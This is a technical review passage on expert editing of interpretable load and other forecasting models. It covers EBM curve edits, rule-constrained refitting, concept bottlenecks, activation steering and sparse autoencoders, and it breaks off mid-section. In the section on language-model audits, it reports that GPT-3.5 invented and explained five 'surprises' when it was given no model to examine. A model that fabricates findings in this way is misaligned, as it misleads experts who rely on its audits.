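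In a second model, which predicts whether children need treatment for sepsis, a physician edited the curve for breathing rate. The risk should not fall as breathing becomes faster than normal, but the learned curve dipped in places. Interpolation would have produced a clean slope, but it would also have erased a plateau at moderately raised rates, which are common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis who are unlikely to need sepsis treatment. The physician instead required that the curve never fall, which removed the dips and kept the plateau. A load engineer faces a similar choice at mild temperatures, where the curve really is flat because people use little heating or cooling.

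#### Checking what the odd stretch represents

Mitchell and colleagues edited an EBM that detects overshooting tops, the domes that strong storms push above the surrounding cloud, in satellite images. The model had learned a curve with a spike at low brightness, which the researchers first attributed to shadows. When they highlighted the pixels responsible, they found small, low clouds and other dark areas. In the training images, these brightness values never occurred within the high storm clouds of interest, so the researchers flattened the spike.

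The model actually captured the shadows in an interaction term for brightness and cloud texture, where they helped it find storm tops, and the researchers left that term alone. If they had trusted their first explanation, they might have edited the correct curve based on a mistaken reason and misjudged the effect of the edit.

They also found that performance suffers when an expert tunes the curves too finely. They recommend choosing edits on the training data, checking them on separate validation data only after a first round of changes, and avoiding major changes based on any single image. When editing a load-forecasting model, an expert following this advice would not redraw a curve to fit one remembered holiday.

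### Constraining a curve and refitting

Yang and colleagues object that GAM Changer leaves the other curves fixed, which can magnify the error. In their tool for electricity load, experts give the model a rule, and it refits every curve. The model minimises

Σᵢ wᵢ (yᵢ − Σ_d f_d(xᵢᵈ))², subject to f_d ∈ A_d for every input d

where yᵢ is the load at time i, xᵢᵈ is the value of input d at that time, wᵢ is the weight of that reading, and A_d is the set of curves that obey the expert's rules for input d. An expert can change the weights or the rules.

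An expert can apply four rules, which require a curve to rise, fall, be convex or be concave over a chosen range. In a curve of load against temperature, convex means each extra degree adds more load than the one before, and concave means each adds less. Yang and colleagues describe summer load as convex in temperature between about 27 and 41 °C, and concave above that, once nearly every air conditioner is running.

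#### How the model learns under a rule

The model builds its curves in many small rounds. In each round it takes one input and fits a correction g, made of a few straight pieces, to the remaining errors. It adds a small fraction μ of g to that input's curve, then moves to the next input. Because the pieces are straight lines, the finished temperature curve continues at its last slope beyond the hottest day on record. An EBM's curve stays flat after its last step, which is one reason the EBM performed poorly in record heat in the researchers' tests.

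When the expert has set a rule, the update becomes

f⁽ᵗ⁾ = α f⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ + (1 − α) P(f⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ + μg)

where f⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ is the curve from the previous round and P is a projection, which replaces a curve with a nearby one that obeys the rule. The new curve is a blend of the previous curve and the projected one. In the load experiments α was 0.1 and μ was 0.05, so each round kept a tenth of the previous curve and took the rest from the projection.

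When a rule requires the curve to rise, the exact projection is isotonic regression with equal weights. Yang and colleagues considered this too slow to repeat in every round, so they approximate it by averaging two envelopes. The upper envelope is the lowest rising curve that is nowhere below the original, and the lower envelope is the highest rising curve that is nowhere above it.

| Curve | Values |
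|---|---|
| Original | 10, 16, 12, 12, 18 |
| Upper envelope | 10, 16, 16, 16, 18 |
| Lower envelope | 10, 12, 12, 12, 18 |
| Average of the envelopes | 10, 14, 14, 14, 18 |
| Isotonic regression | 10, 13.33, 13.33, 13.33, 18 |

The computer calculates the upper envelope in one quick pass from left to right, keeping the highest value so far. It calculates the lower envelope in a second quick pass from right to left, keeping the lowest. A curve that already rises stays unchanged.

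The approximation changes the curve slightly more than necessary. Its squared changes add up to 12, compared with 10.67 for isotonic regression. It also raises the average value from 13.6 to 14, whereas isotonic regression preserves the average. The envelopes depend only on the highest and lowest values, so a peak based on two unusual days counts as much as one based on 200 days. Later rounds can correct part of this because they fit the remaining errors using the weights of the individual readings.

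The other rules reuse the same procedure. For a falling curve, the computer reverses the values, makes them rise and reverses them back. For a convex curve, it makes the differences between neighbouring values rise, and for a concave curve, it makes them fall. For example, suppose a curve that should be convex has the values 0, 1, 4, 5 and 9 at evenly spaced temperatures. The differences are 1, 3, 1 and 4, which the envelope method changes to 1, 2, 2 and 4. Adding these up, starting from 0, gives the new values 0, 1, 3, 5 and 9.

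#### Giving some days more weight

Experts who can't state a rule can point to past days that resemble the one they are worried about. In their test on extreme heat, Yang and colleagues doubled the weight of such days 16 times. If every doubling applied to the same days, each reading from those days counted 65,536 times as much as an ordinary one. The dataset has 43,488 readings, so one reweighted reading would outweigh all the ordinary ones combined.

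After the reweighting, the data at the cool end of the temperature curve had almost no influence on the fit, so that end needed a rule to repair it. The reweighting and the rule together lowered the error on the one extremely hot test day. Because reweighting has such wide effects, an expert should then inspect the whole curve, including temperatures far from those that prompted the edit.

The tool is part of a commercial platform. *eForecaster* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that systems built on the platform operate in seven Chinese provinces and have reduced mean absolute error by 39.8% to 77.0%. These reductions are for whole forecasting systems, so they don't show what expert edits contributed.

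Newer software offers a wider choice of rules. *ParamBoost* (Salvadé and Hillel, 2026) builds an additive model from smooth cubic pieces. Users can require a curve to rise, be convex, or have no jumps or sharp corners, and they can restrict which inputs may interact. On several real datasets, these constraints modestly reduced predictive performance. A rule can improve forecasts if it is true where the data are thin, as with record heat, but it can't improve the best possible fit to the training data because it narrows the choice of curves.

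### Whether to refit

Refitting a model after an edit changes the edit's effect. Suppose that 60% of July days are hot, and that a model's errors average zero on both hot and cool July days. An expert then raises the temperature curve by 1 GW for hot days. If, for simplicity, only the model's July value can change in the refit, that value falls by 0.6 GW, because this minimises the squared error over the month.

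| July days | Share | Average error without refitting | Average error after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | 60% | 1 GW too high | 0.4 GW too high |
| Cool | 40% | None | 0.6 GW too low |

The edit adds 0.60 to the mean squared error on the old data, but only 0.24 with refitting. After refitting, however, the forecasts for cool July days are too low, although the expert did not edit them and may never look at them.

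Now suppose the expert was right about the coming summer. Households have bought more air conditioners, and hot days will need 1 GW more than before. The model without refitting is correct on average on all July days. The refitted model is 0.6 GW too low on hot and cool days alike, because refitting adjusted it to summers with fewer air conditioners.

Whether to refit therefore depends on the reason for the edit. If the July value had wrongly absorbed part of the effect of temperature, refitting allows that part to return to the temperature curve. If the expert knows that the future will differ from the data, refitting counteracts the edit. An expert who does refit should compare all the curves before and after, since any of them may have changed.

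*The Squealer* (2026) describes a prototype that lets users hear how much an edit conflicts with the data. The user clicks on a plot to add an imaginary data point and sets how strongly it pulls on the fitted curve. The curve refits at once, and the program plays a sound whose pitch depends on how much worse the new curve fits the real data. With a tool like this, a load engineer could add a point at 42 °C and hear how much the edit worsens the fit. Above the range of the data, even a wrong edit might barely worsen the fit, because there are no observations there to test it against.

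#### When a wrong-looking curve is useful

Leaving the other curves alone has its own drawback if the model's predictions depended on the part that the expert removes. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2026) gives a detailed example from an EBM classifier that predicts where an earthquake makes the ground slide sideways, using data from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. Shallow groundwater should make sliding more likely, but the model's curve showed the opposite for water less than 0.7 metres down. Only 21 training sites had water that shallow, and only two of them slid.

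The researchers replaced the groundwater and shaking curves with smooth curves fitted to the parts they trusted. They drew a step by hand for distance to the nearest river. They then used the edited curves to build new versions of the related interaction terms, each a grid of 30 by 30 cells. They replaced only the original cells that differed from the new version by more than 40% of the term's range, which was about 12% of the grid for groundwater and shaking. They didn't retrain the model.

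Accuracy on the test data fell from 80% to 75%. The edits corrected 56 predictions and spoiled 109, mostly by predicting slides that hadn't happened. One spoiled prediction was for a site that shook strongly, 90 metres from the river, but didn't slide. The original model got it right because of an interaction term that made strong shaking near a river count heavily against sliding, when physically it should make sliding more likely.

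Hsiao and colleagues suspect that soil type, which was not an input to the model, explains such sites. The original model had compensated with its other inputs. The researchers prefer the edited model because its curves agree with physics, and it may well be safer to use for an earthquake elsewhere. On the Christchurch data, however, the physically wrong curves contained real information.

A load curve that falls above 39 °C could have a similar cause. If the authorities had told factories to reduce their consumption on the hottest days, the fall in demand would be real. An engineer who edited the curve to rise would then be forecasting demand without such an order. Where records of the orders exist, it is better to add them as an input so that the temperature curve represents only the effect of temperature.

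### Edits proposed by language models

Checking dozens of curves for odd stretches is slow, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023) converted each curve of a pneumonia model into a text list of ranges and values. They gave the lists one at a time to GPT-4, then a leading language model. It flagged, for example, a fall in predicted risk at heart rates between 170 and 200, and listed scarce data or an unrecorded cause as possible reasons. The researchers say GPT-4 can also suggest repairs, but their pneumonia examples only show it identifying and explaining anomalies.

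The method has the same advantage for a language model as for a person, because each curve can be understood on its own. Language models and people also share some weaknesses. GPT-4's descriptions changed when the researchers shifted a curve up or down without altering its shape, and Lengerich and colleagues had seen the same thing in human experts who were new to these plots. More seriously, when the researchers asked the older GPT-3.5 for surprises without giving it any model, it invented five and explained each one. GPT-4 replied that it had no graphs to examine. Papers about the pneumonia model may also have been in the language models' training data, so an apparent discovery could have been recalled from those papers.

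*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) tests a newer language model on a harder task, in which it can only query a clinical model and see its outputs. The language model found planted flaws in 96% of blinded runs, though a script written for the purpose also found nearly all of them. It was much less reliable at identifying which surprising relationships were real. Only about one in nine of those it proposed held in later patients, roughly twice the rate for random pairs of inputs.

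This difference matters for editing because an expert needs to know whether an odd stretch of a curve is an error before removing it. A load engineer could use a language model to learn that the temperature curve falls above 39 °C, but would still have to look up the days that produced that stretch, as Mitchell and colleagues did with the pixels that produced their spike.

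## Can experts intervene inside a neural forecaster?

Most neural forecasters have no curve that an expert could redraw. Some researchers therefore train the network so that certain internal units stand for named concepts. Others look for patterns in a finished network's internal numbers that they can strengthen or remove. Both approaches can change a forecast. In the published experiments, however, the researchers made the changes themselves, usually with a script, and no grid operator or other domain expert is reported to have made one.

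### Correcting one forecast or changing the model

In a standard concept bottleneck, the network first calculates a value between 0 and 1 for each named concept and then predicts from those values alone. Imagine a load forecaster with two such units:

load in GW = 50 + 20 × hot day − 10 × holiday

Suppose a government announces a holiday at short notice, and the network, which has no record of it, sets the holiday unit to 0.2. An operator who overwrites this value with 1 lowers the forecast by 8 GW. The next day, the network recalculates the unit and the correction is lost. Overwriting a unit is therefore closer to judgmental adjustment than to editing the model, except that the operator corrects a reason for the forecast and the model calculates the size of the adjustment.

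To change the model permanently, the operator would have to change the −10, perhaps to −14. This would change every later forecast in which the holiday unit is active, just as redrawing a curve in an additive model does. In a real network, the layers after the bottleneck usually spread this effect over many weights, so a person can overwrite the unit's value much more easily than change its effect. Almost all the experiments on concept bottlenecks test overwriting.

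### Aligning a transformer with chosen concepts

A standard bottleneck needs a label for every concept in every training example. Van Sprang, Acar and Zuidema (2024), in *Enforcing Interpretability in Time Series Transformers*, avoid this by training part of a network to resemble something already readable. They use Autoformer, a transformer for long-range forecasting. Each of its layers contains an attention block, which relates different stretches of the series to one another, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the result.

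The researchers made the second of three encoder layers the bottleneck and divided one of its blocks into three components. They trained one component to resemble the forecasts of a simple autoregressive model, which predicts the next value as a weighted sum of past values, and another to resemble the hour of the day. They left the third free to learn anything else. They also removed the shortcut that normally lets information bypass the block.

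They measured resemblance with centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1. CKA compares every pair of examples within the component, compares the same pairs within the concept, and then checks whether the two patterns of similarity match. In a component that represents the hour, for instance, 18:00 on Monday should be close to 18:00 on Tuesday. Training minimised

Loss = 0.7 × MSE + 0.3 × (1 − average CKA of the two named components)

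They trained each version five times on six public datasets. The electricity data contain the hourly consumption of 321 customers from 2012 to 2014, and the transformer data contain the load and oil temperature of electrical transformers. The forecast horizon was 24 steps for the illness data and 96 for the other datasets. The table gives the MSE on held-out data.

| Dataset | Autoregressive model | No bottleneck | Feed-forward bottleneck | Attention bottleneck |
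|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.497 | 0.280 | 0.207 | 0.231 |
| Road traffic | 0.420 | 0.619 | 0.393 | 0.642 |
| Weather | 0.006 | 0.269 | 0.271 | 0.290 |
| Illness | 1.027 | 3.405 | 3.661 | 3.586 |
| Exchange rates | 0.082 | 0.152 | 0.155 | 0.195 |
| Electrical transformers | 0.034 | 0.155 | 0.174 | 0.177 |

The feed-forward bottleneck reduced accuracy on electricity little, if at all, and probably didn't improve it. The model without a bottleneck scored worse, at 0.280, but the standard deviation across its five runs was 0.165, so at least one run probably went badly. In another set of runs, the same kind of model scored 0.202. On four of the datasets, the autoregressive model beat every transformer, and it is readable without a bottleneck.

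#### Replacing the time component

Van Sprang and colleagues then delayed the electricity model's timestamps by up to 23 hours and left the consumption values unchanged. To repair the forecast, they also ran the model with the correct timestamps and copied the time component's activations from that run into the faulty one. The other two components kept the values they had calculated from the delayed timestamps.

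In the feed-forward bottleneck, this replacement reduced the error at every shift and brought it close to the error with correct timestamps, which averaged 0.207. In the attention bottleneck, it made the forecasts worse at smaller shifts, which matter in practice because a meter that misses a daylight-saving change is wrong by one hour. The errors at individual shifts appear only in a chart.

The CKA scores would have suggested the opposite result. The attention bottleneck's time component scored 0.99 for similarity to the hour of the day, and the feed-forward one only 0.77. But a high score for one component doesn't rule out that other components also encode the time. If the other attention heads still encoded the wrong time, the next layer would have received two conflicting times after the repair. The researchers suspect that the attention heads represent time in a more complex way.

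The experiment shows that one component can be replaced without retraining. But the replacement came from a run with the correct timestamps, and anyone who has those could give them to the model instead. An operator also couldn't have typed in "18:00", because the component is a block of numbers rather than a single unit.

### Concepts from a language model

ConceptTS has units that a person could set directly. Jiang, Chen and Liu (2026) used it to forecast PM2.5 (fine-particle pollution) at three sites in Beijing. A language model receives a statistical summary of the training data and proposes concepts, each with a name, a description and a short program that tests for it. The program for "cold", for example, checks whether the average temperature is below a threshold. These programs label the training data, so nobody has to do it by hand. The forecaster doesn't need the language model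 afterwards.

The concepts form three bottlenecks, which describe the past four days, the coming four days as a whole, and short blocks within those days. For each concept, the model learns one list of numbers for "active" and another for "inactive". If the network gives the concept a probability p, it passes on

p × active + (1 − p) × inactive

The two lists are the same for every forecast, so only p can carry information about the current case. Setting p to 1 is a one-time correction. Changing the "active" list would be a permanent edit, but its 16 numbers have no individual meaning.

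Jiang and colleagues tested how much the forecast depends on each bottleneck by replacing every activation in it with that concept's average over the test data. This keeps each value within its normal range but removes everything specific to the current case. They did not retrain the model, because retraining could have moved the same information into the remaining concepts.

| Activations replaced by their averages | MAE (µg/m³) |
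|---|---|
| None | 15.042 |
| Past four days | 15.079 |
| Coming four days as a whole | 16.454 |
| Short blocks | 58.236 |

The forecast clearly depends on the activations for the short blocks but hardly on those for the past, so an expert who corrected a concept in the latter would barely change the forecast. Because the test replaced a whole bottleneck at a time, it can't show which concepts matter, or whether a unit's name describes the information that the forecast uses.

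In a separate test, the researchers varied one concept, calm wind, from 0 to 1 in two cases. Predicted pollution rose in both, as it should when air isn't moving. This is closer to what an expert would do, but a script made the changes and the test didn't measure whether the forecasts improved.

The model also received the actual future weather and levels of other pollutants, including PM10, which includes PM2.5. When it had only past data, its MAE at one site rose from 12.71 to 55.59. The main experiments therefore show how concepts work when future conditions are known, which is an easier task than a real forecaster faces.

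### When a unit carries more than its name

Jiang and colleagues also replaced all the activations with the correct yes-or-no labels, which raised the MAE from 15.371 to 23.331. If the units represented only the concepts they are named after, this should have helped or made little difference. Reversing the correct labels raised the MAE to 99.661, so the forecast depends on the units. The researchers suggest that the activations also represent degrees, such as "very cold" and "slightly cold", which a yes-or-no label cannot represent.

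This is an example of concept leakage, in which a unit carries information beyond the concept it is named after. According to van Sprang and colleagues, leakage can occur when a model learns the concepts and the final prediction together and its units can take values between 0 and 1. Training then favors using those values to encode any information that improves the prediction.

Leakage can make a correction fail. Suppose that in the imaginary load forecaster, "hot day" means a maximum above 30 °C, but the unit also encodes how hot the day is.

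| Maximum temperature | Correct label | Activation | Load forecast (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 °C | 0 | 0.4 | 58 |
| 31 °C | 1 | 0.6 | 62 |
| 35 °C | 1 | 0.8 | 66 |
| 39 °C | 1 | 1.0 | 70 |

A faulty weather feed reports 29 °C on a day that will reach 31 °C, so the forecast is 58 GW when the load will be 62 GW. The operator knows that the day will be hot and sets the unit to 1, which raises the forecast to 70 GW. The setting is correct according to the unit's name, but the error doubles from 4 GW to 8 GW. More units with narrower meanings, such as "above 35 °C", would reduce the problem but give the operator more to check and correct.

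#### Information that bypasses the readable part

A model can also let information bypass its concepts. ConceptTS has an optional channel for this, and a penalty during training controls how much the model uses it. With a weak penalty, the MAE was 12.71 for the full model and 33.07 for the concepts alone. With a strong penalty, the MAE was 15.35 for the full model and 15.43 for the concepts alone. An expert who corrects the concepts therefore has the least control over the forecast in the most accurate version.

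Jiang and colleagues report a similar bypass in ProtoTS, the prototype forecaster. By their account, it multiplies each prototype's contribution by an extra factor, which a small network calculates from the day's internal position:

forecast = sum of (prototype weight × extra factor × curve)

When they trained ProtoTS on their own data with 12 root prototypes, the average weights were all close to 1/12, and the extra factors carried most of the information about each case. Accuracy dropped noticeably when they strengthened the entropy term enough to make the weights more uneven.

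Nearly equal weights don't show an expert which curve drives a ProtoTS forecast, and the extra factor scales the effect of any edit the expert makes to a curve. This factor can also move a forecast outside the range of its curves, which the weights alone can't do. The problem may not arise on load data, where daily patterns are more regular, but an operator should check the extra factors before relying on the weights.

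### Concepts learned from recordings

*Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues, 2026) presents ConceptTime, a system that learns its concepts from recordings instead of starting with named ones. ConceptTime classifies recordings, such as brain signals with and without a seizure, so it offers only indirect evidence about forecasting. But it contains a forecaster that predicts a range of likely values for each next observation. Surprise is high when the actual value is unlikely under that prediction.

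ConceptTime divides the recording at moments of high surprise. It summarises each segment by what the forecaster predicted and how the signal differed from that prediction, then groups similar segments into 8, 16 or 32 concepts. A small classifier receives only how closely each segment matches each concept. When trained with all the labels, it reached 98.4% accuracy on the seizure data, about the same as the best opaque model. On a dataset of human activities, it reached 88.9%, compared with 97.3% for the best opaque model.

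The classifier receives only the concepts, so its classification depends on them by design. Abeywickrama and colleagues tested which segments matter by deleting those that best matched a concept, and accuracy fell faster than with random deletions. However, nobody corrected a concept and checked whether the classification improved.

The system never sees the class labels while learning the concepts, which keeps label information out of them during training. The paper therefore describes the concepts as immune to leakage. But people name the concepts afterwards, and a concept named "seizure onset" might also include sudden movements. An expert who overwrote it would face the same problem as the operator with the "hot day" unit.

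ConceptTime's most useful idea for a prototype forecaster may be its separate score for how far a recording lies from every concept. As in ProtoTS, the relative weights alone can't show whether a case is unlike anything in training. In tests with noise added to the activity recordings, the score ranked a noisy recording as more unusual than a clean one 86% of the time at the lowest noise level and 99% at the highest. A load operator could use a similar score to see when no prototype fits the next day.

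### Steering foundation models

Time-series foundation models are networks trained on large collections of time series to forecast new ones without further training. Their units normally have no names. In *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2024) steer two of these models, MOMENT and Chronos, by adding a pattern to their activations.

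To find a pattern for seasonality, the researchers generated many constant series and many sine waves and passed both through the model. At each layer, they subtracted the median activations for the constant series from those for the sine waves. While the model processed a new series, they added this difference S to its activations h:

h ← h + λS

The number λ sets the strength of the steering. When the models received a constant series, adding a periodic pattern made their output periodic. A pattern from rising series added an upward trend, and a mixture of the two patterns added both. The steering had to change every position in the series, and the right λ was about 0.1 for Chronos and 1 for MOMENT. The results are plots rather than error scores, so they show that steering changes forecasts, but not that it improves them. *EIDOS* (2026) applies similar steering to real weather and solar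 data.

Steering leaves the model's weights unchanged, so an operator could use it for one forecast or leave it on for all of them. But the steering strength, λ, isn't measured in gigawatts, so an operator who expects 3 GW of extra evening load would have to try different values until the forecast looked right, and might find it easier to add 3 GW to the finished forecast.

*time2time* (Sanyal, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) takes the pattern from a real event instead. The researchers ran two foundation models on stock index data from a calm period and rescaled the activations in one layer to have the same mean and standard deviation as during a market crash. The models then predicted a downturn. Using calm statistics during a crash had the opposite effect. The researchers conclude that the models have a concept of a crash, but the models may be responding only to the falling and volatile prices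 that occur in one. The researchers propose using the method for stress tests, where a forecast can be useful even if the event never happens.

In *Dynamical Parameters*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) show why successful steering can be misleading. They gave nine foundation models pairs of artificial series that differed in only one property, such as the slope of a trend. In 42 of 63 combinations of model and property, a linear readout recovered the property from the model's activations almost as well as a reference method with extra information. Yet the median change in the forecast was only 0.46 of the reference response, and three models shifted their forecasts in the wrong direction when the slope changed.

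The researchers could produce the expected change in the forecast by calculating an adjustment to the activations, but changing the series itself usually moved the activations in a different direction. An operator could therefore find an activation pattern that raises the forecast and mistake it for the model's representation of a trend, even though the model doesn't use that pattern when real load starts to rise.

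### Searching for features with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a forecaster's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Researchers can remove one feature and see how the forecast changes. In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) trained autoencoders at six points in a large version of Chronos, with 8,192 features at each point. Automatic labelling matched only 17.2% of the features to a familiar pattern, such as seasonality or a sudden change in level.

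Mishra removed features one at a time in 392 tests, and the forecast error rose every time. The paper treats this as evidence that the model uses all of them. However, in the largest set of tests, on 200 features in one layer, the increase was almost the same for every feature, averaging 2.37 with a standard deviation of 0.03. Much of the increase may therefore have come from replacing the original activations with the autoencoder's imperfect copy. In another test on that layer, removing 64 features together reduced the error from 3.62 to 2.73.

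Liu and Xie (2026), in *TSAE*, studied PatchTST, a transformer forecaster, on three datasets from electrical transformers. For a fairer comparison, each feature they selected for removal had a control, which they also removed, that was active about as often but matched a physical pattern less closely. Removing selected features that the model shares across variables shifted the forecasts 2.0 to 2.4 times as much as removing the controls. For features specific to one variable, the ratio was 2.97 on one dataset but only 1.06 and 1.30 on the others.

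Liu and Xie looked most closely at two shared features, both of which tracked the steepness of the series. They acknowledge that such shape statistics can miss meanings specific to a field. De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object more generally that researchers explain the internal calculations of deep time-series models without checking whether these match how people reason about the subject. A load engineer who wants to correct the forecast for Spring Festival may find only a feature for steep slopes, which is also active on every ordinary morning when demand rises.

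## What can an edit guarantee?

If an operator redraws the holiday curve and keeps the rest of the model fixed, they can use simple arithmetic to work out beforehand exactly what will happen to the forecast for an ordinary Tuesday in June. Refitting the model removes some of the guarantees that hold when the rest is fixed. In either case, no calculation can show that the expert was right to make the edit.

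### When the rest of the model stays fixed

Raising a prototype's curve by d changes each forecast by w × d, where w is the prototype's weight in that forecast. An extra factor like the one Jiang and colleagues describe in ProtoTS would multiply this change. Because softmax gives every prototype some weight on every day, the edit changes every forecast in the year.

These small effects add up. Suppose the holiday prototype has a weight of 0.6 on 30 holidays and 0.02 on the other 335 days. Raising its curve by 10 adds 6 to each holiday forecast and 0.2 to each of the others. Over the year, the edit adds a total of 180 to the holiday forecasts and 67 to the rest, so 27% of the total change falls on days the expert wasn't trying to correct.

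With straight-line distances, a prototype's weight can't even get arbitrarily close to zero. A day's distances to two prototypes can't differ by more than the distance between those prototypes. In the earlier example, one festival day was at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from the holiday, winter and non-workday prototypes. The holiday prototype must therefore be within 3 of the winter one and within 4 of the non-workday one. On any possible day, its weight is at least

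1 / (1 + e³ + e⁴) = 0.013

Raising the holiday curve by 10 therefore raises every forecast by at least 0.13. The same reasoning gives a maximum weight of 0.936, so no forecast rises by more than 9.4.

The minimum weight depends on how the model measures distance. Peng and colleagues use straight-line distance but also compare their prototypes to a Gaussian mixture, which requires squared distances. If the code squares the distances, the weights are still positive but have no minimum above zero, so an edit can be much more local.

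#### Splitting and adding

A split replaces the parent's value p with a blend of its children's values pₖ. If vₖ is each child's weight within the family, the forecast changes by

w × Σₖ vₖ (pₖ − p)

The child weights add up to 1, so a split changes the forecast by at most the parent's weight times the largest gap between a child's value and the parent's. In the earlier example, the holiday curve had a value of 100 and a weight of 0.665, and its children had values of 110 and 80. The largest gap is 20, so the split can change the forecast by at most 13.3. The actual change was only 1.3 because one child raised the forecast and the other lowered it. On a working day when the holiday prototype has a weight of 0.02, the limit is 0.4. An operator can calculate this limit for every past day before using the new model.

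Adding a root has a wider effect because it reduces the weight of every other root. The table shows how adding a fourth root at a distance of 2 affects the festival day.

| Root prototype | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| Holiday | 0.665 | 0.534 |
| Winter | 0.245 | 0.197 |
| Non-workday | 0.090 | 0.072 |
| New root | none | 0.197 |

Every old weight falls by the same 19.7%, so the old prototypes keep the same weights relative to one another. If the new root has weight u and value c, the forecast changes by u × (c − old forecast). A new curve with a value of 40 would lower this forecast from 91.5 to 81.4.

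#### Edits to an additive model

An additive model offers a stronger guarantee, because editing one range of the temperature curve changes only the forecasts for temperatures in that range. But this holds only for a single calculation, and some forecasters predict one step at a time, using each forecast as an input to the next. Peng and colleagues ran pyGAM, an additive-model program, this way when comparing it with ProtoTS. Suppose each extra gigawatt of load at one step adds 0.8 GW to the forecast for the next. An edit that adds 1 GW at 15:00 then adds 0.8 GW, 0.64 GW and 0.51 GW to the next three forecasts, even if the temperature has left the edited range. If the temperature stays in the range all afternoon, the edit adds another 1 GW at every step, and the total increase in each forecast climbs towards 5 GW.

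### A split can't worsen the best possible fit

Once the model trains again, an expert can no longer calculate the new forecasts in advance. But a split is still guaranteed not to raise the model's lowest possible error on the training data. If both children start with their parent's curve, their blend is that same curve, whatever their positions, so the split model can reproduce every forecast of the old one.

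The training loss also includes the entropy penalty, which one version of the paper writes with the correct minus sign. The penalty depends only on the root weights, and copying the curves doesn't change those weights, so the guarantee covers the whole loss.

However, training may not find the best fit. Peng and colleagues do not specify how they initialise the children. Children that start with random curves could make the forecasts worse at first, and training might never fully recover. Children that start with identical curves and positions would receive identical updates and stay identical. One solution is to start them with the same curve but different positions. This leaves the forecasts unchanged at the start, and each child then learns more from the days nearest to it. If the operator also keeps the best version found during training, the final training loss can't exceed the loss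 before the split.

Adding a copy as a new root, however, can change the forecast. A second holiday root with the same curve and position would double the holiday prototype's share before rescaling, raising the total holiday weight from 0.665 to 0.799 and the forecast from 91.5 to 94.9. A new root leaves the old forecasts almost unchanged only if it starts far from every day in the data, where its weight is close to zero.

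#### Too few festivals

A better fit to the training data doesn't guarantee better forecasts. Suppose an expert separates the days before Spring Festival from the festival itself, but average load at 19:00 is the same in both periods. The data cover three festivals, so each period has three cases. The cases vary independently around the true average with variance σ², and the model predicts the average of its training cases.

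| | One curve for both periods | One curve for each period |
|---|---|---|
| Expected MSE on the three training festivals | 0.83 σ² | 0.67 σ² |
| Expected MSE on a new festival | 1.17 σ² | 1.33 σ² |

The useless split lowers the expected training error by 20% but raises the expected error at the next festival by 14%. With only three cases, each curve fits the chance variation in those years.

A split improves the expected forecast if the real difference between the two periods is large enough. With n cases of each kind, a shared curve misses both averages by half the difference, δ/2. Separate curves remove this error, but each relies on half as many cases, which adds σ²/(2n) to the expected squared error. The split therefore helps if

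δ > σ × √(2/n)

With three festivals, a split is worthwhile only if the difference exceeds 0.82σ. Three years contain about 156 Mondays and 156 Tuesdays, so a difference of 0.11σ, about one-seventh as large, is enough to justify splitting them.

This shortage is easy to miss because there are so many readings. The ProtoTS load data have a reading every 15 minutes, so three seven-day festivals contain 2,016 readings. But readings from the same festival share that year's weather and economic conditions, so the 2,016 readings provide far less information than 2,016 independent cases would. If the operator sets one festival aside for testing, two remain for training and the threshold rises to σ. Setting aside another to choose the edit leaves one for training and raises the threshold to 1.41σ.

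How the expert divides the days also matters. A split between the days before the festival and the festival itself still gives each child node some days from all three years. But a split by length of break would put all of a year's days in the same node. The break lasted seven days in 2023 and eight in both 2024 and 2025, so the node for seven-day breaks would have data from only one festival.

Soft weights ease the shortage a little, because each ProtoTS curve also learns from other days in proportion to its weight on them. But this pulls the festival curve towards the pattern of non-festival days, from which the expert was trying to separate it.

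### Rules that survive refitting

In Yang and colleagues' tool, an expert can require the temperature curve to rise, and the rule holds while the model refits. The guarantee depends on the set of rising curves being convex, which means that a blend of any two rising curves also rises. The sets of falling, convex and concave curves are convex too.

In each round of training, the new curve is a weighted average of the previous curve, with weight α, and a projected curve that obeys the rule. If the previous curve already rises, both curves in the average rise, so the new curve rises too, and the same holds for every later round.

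When an expert adds a rule to a finished model, the curve usually violates it at first. Suppose the rule forbids any fall, but the curve falls by 2 GW between 39 and 41 °C. The projected curve doesn't fall anywhere, so the blend can fall by at most α × 2 GW. The load experiments used an α of 0.1, which limits the fall to 0.2 GW after one round, 0.02 GW after two, and less than one watt after ten. With an α of 0.9, it would take 44 rounds to reduce the fall to 1% of its original size.

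The tool's quick approximation to the projection doesn't weaken this guarantee, because the average of two rising envelopes also rises.

#### A rising curve can still produce a falling forecast

The rule applies to one curve over one range, but the forecast depends on all the curves, including those for past temperatures. Suppose an expert requires load to rise with today's temperature, and refitting produces these slopes:

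- today's temperature: +1.0 GW per °C
- yesterday's temperature: −0.6 GW per °C
- the temperature two days ago: −0.7 GW per °C

A heat wave then raises the temperature from 35 to 40 °C and keeps it there. The table shows how much each curve changes the forecast, in gigawatts, compared with before the heat wave.

| Day of heat wave | Today's temperature | Yesterday's temperature | Two days ago | Total |
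|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +5.0 | 0 | 0 | +5.0 |
| Second | +5.0 | −3.0 | 0 | +2.0 |
| Third | +5.0 | −3.0 | −3.5 | −1.5 |

By the third day, the forecast is 1.5 GW lower than before the heat wave, although the model has satisfied the expert's rule throughout. Real load tends to rise as hot weather continues.

If the expert requires all three temperature curves to rise, their combined contribution can't fall when all three temperatures rise. But the model has 18 inputs, and others, such as solar radiation and past load, could still offset that contribution. To check the total, an operator should run the model on an imaginary heat wave in which all the related inputs change together.

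### Correlated inputs have no single correct division of credit

The training data may not rule out the falling curves in this example, even though they might look like obvious mistakes. Suppose every hot or cool spell in the data lasted so long that yesterday's temperature was effectively always the same as today's. The three models below would then fit the data equally well. The last two columns show how much each forecast rises when the temperature goes up by 5 °C.

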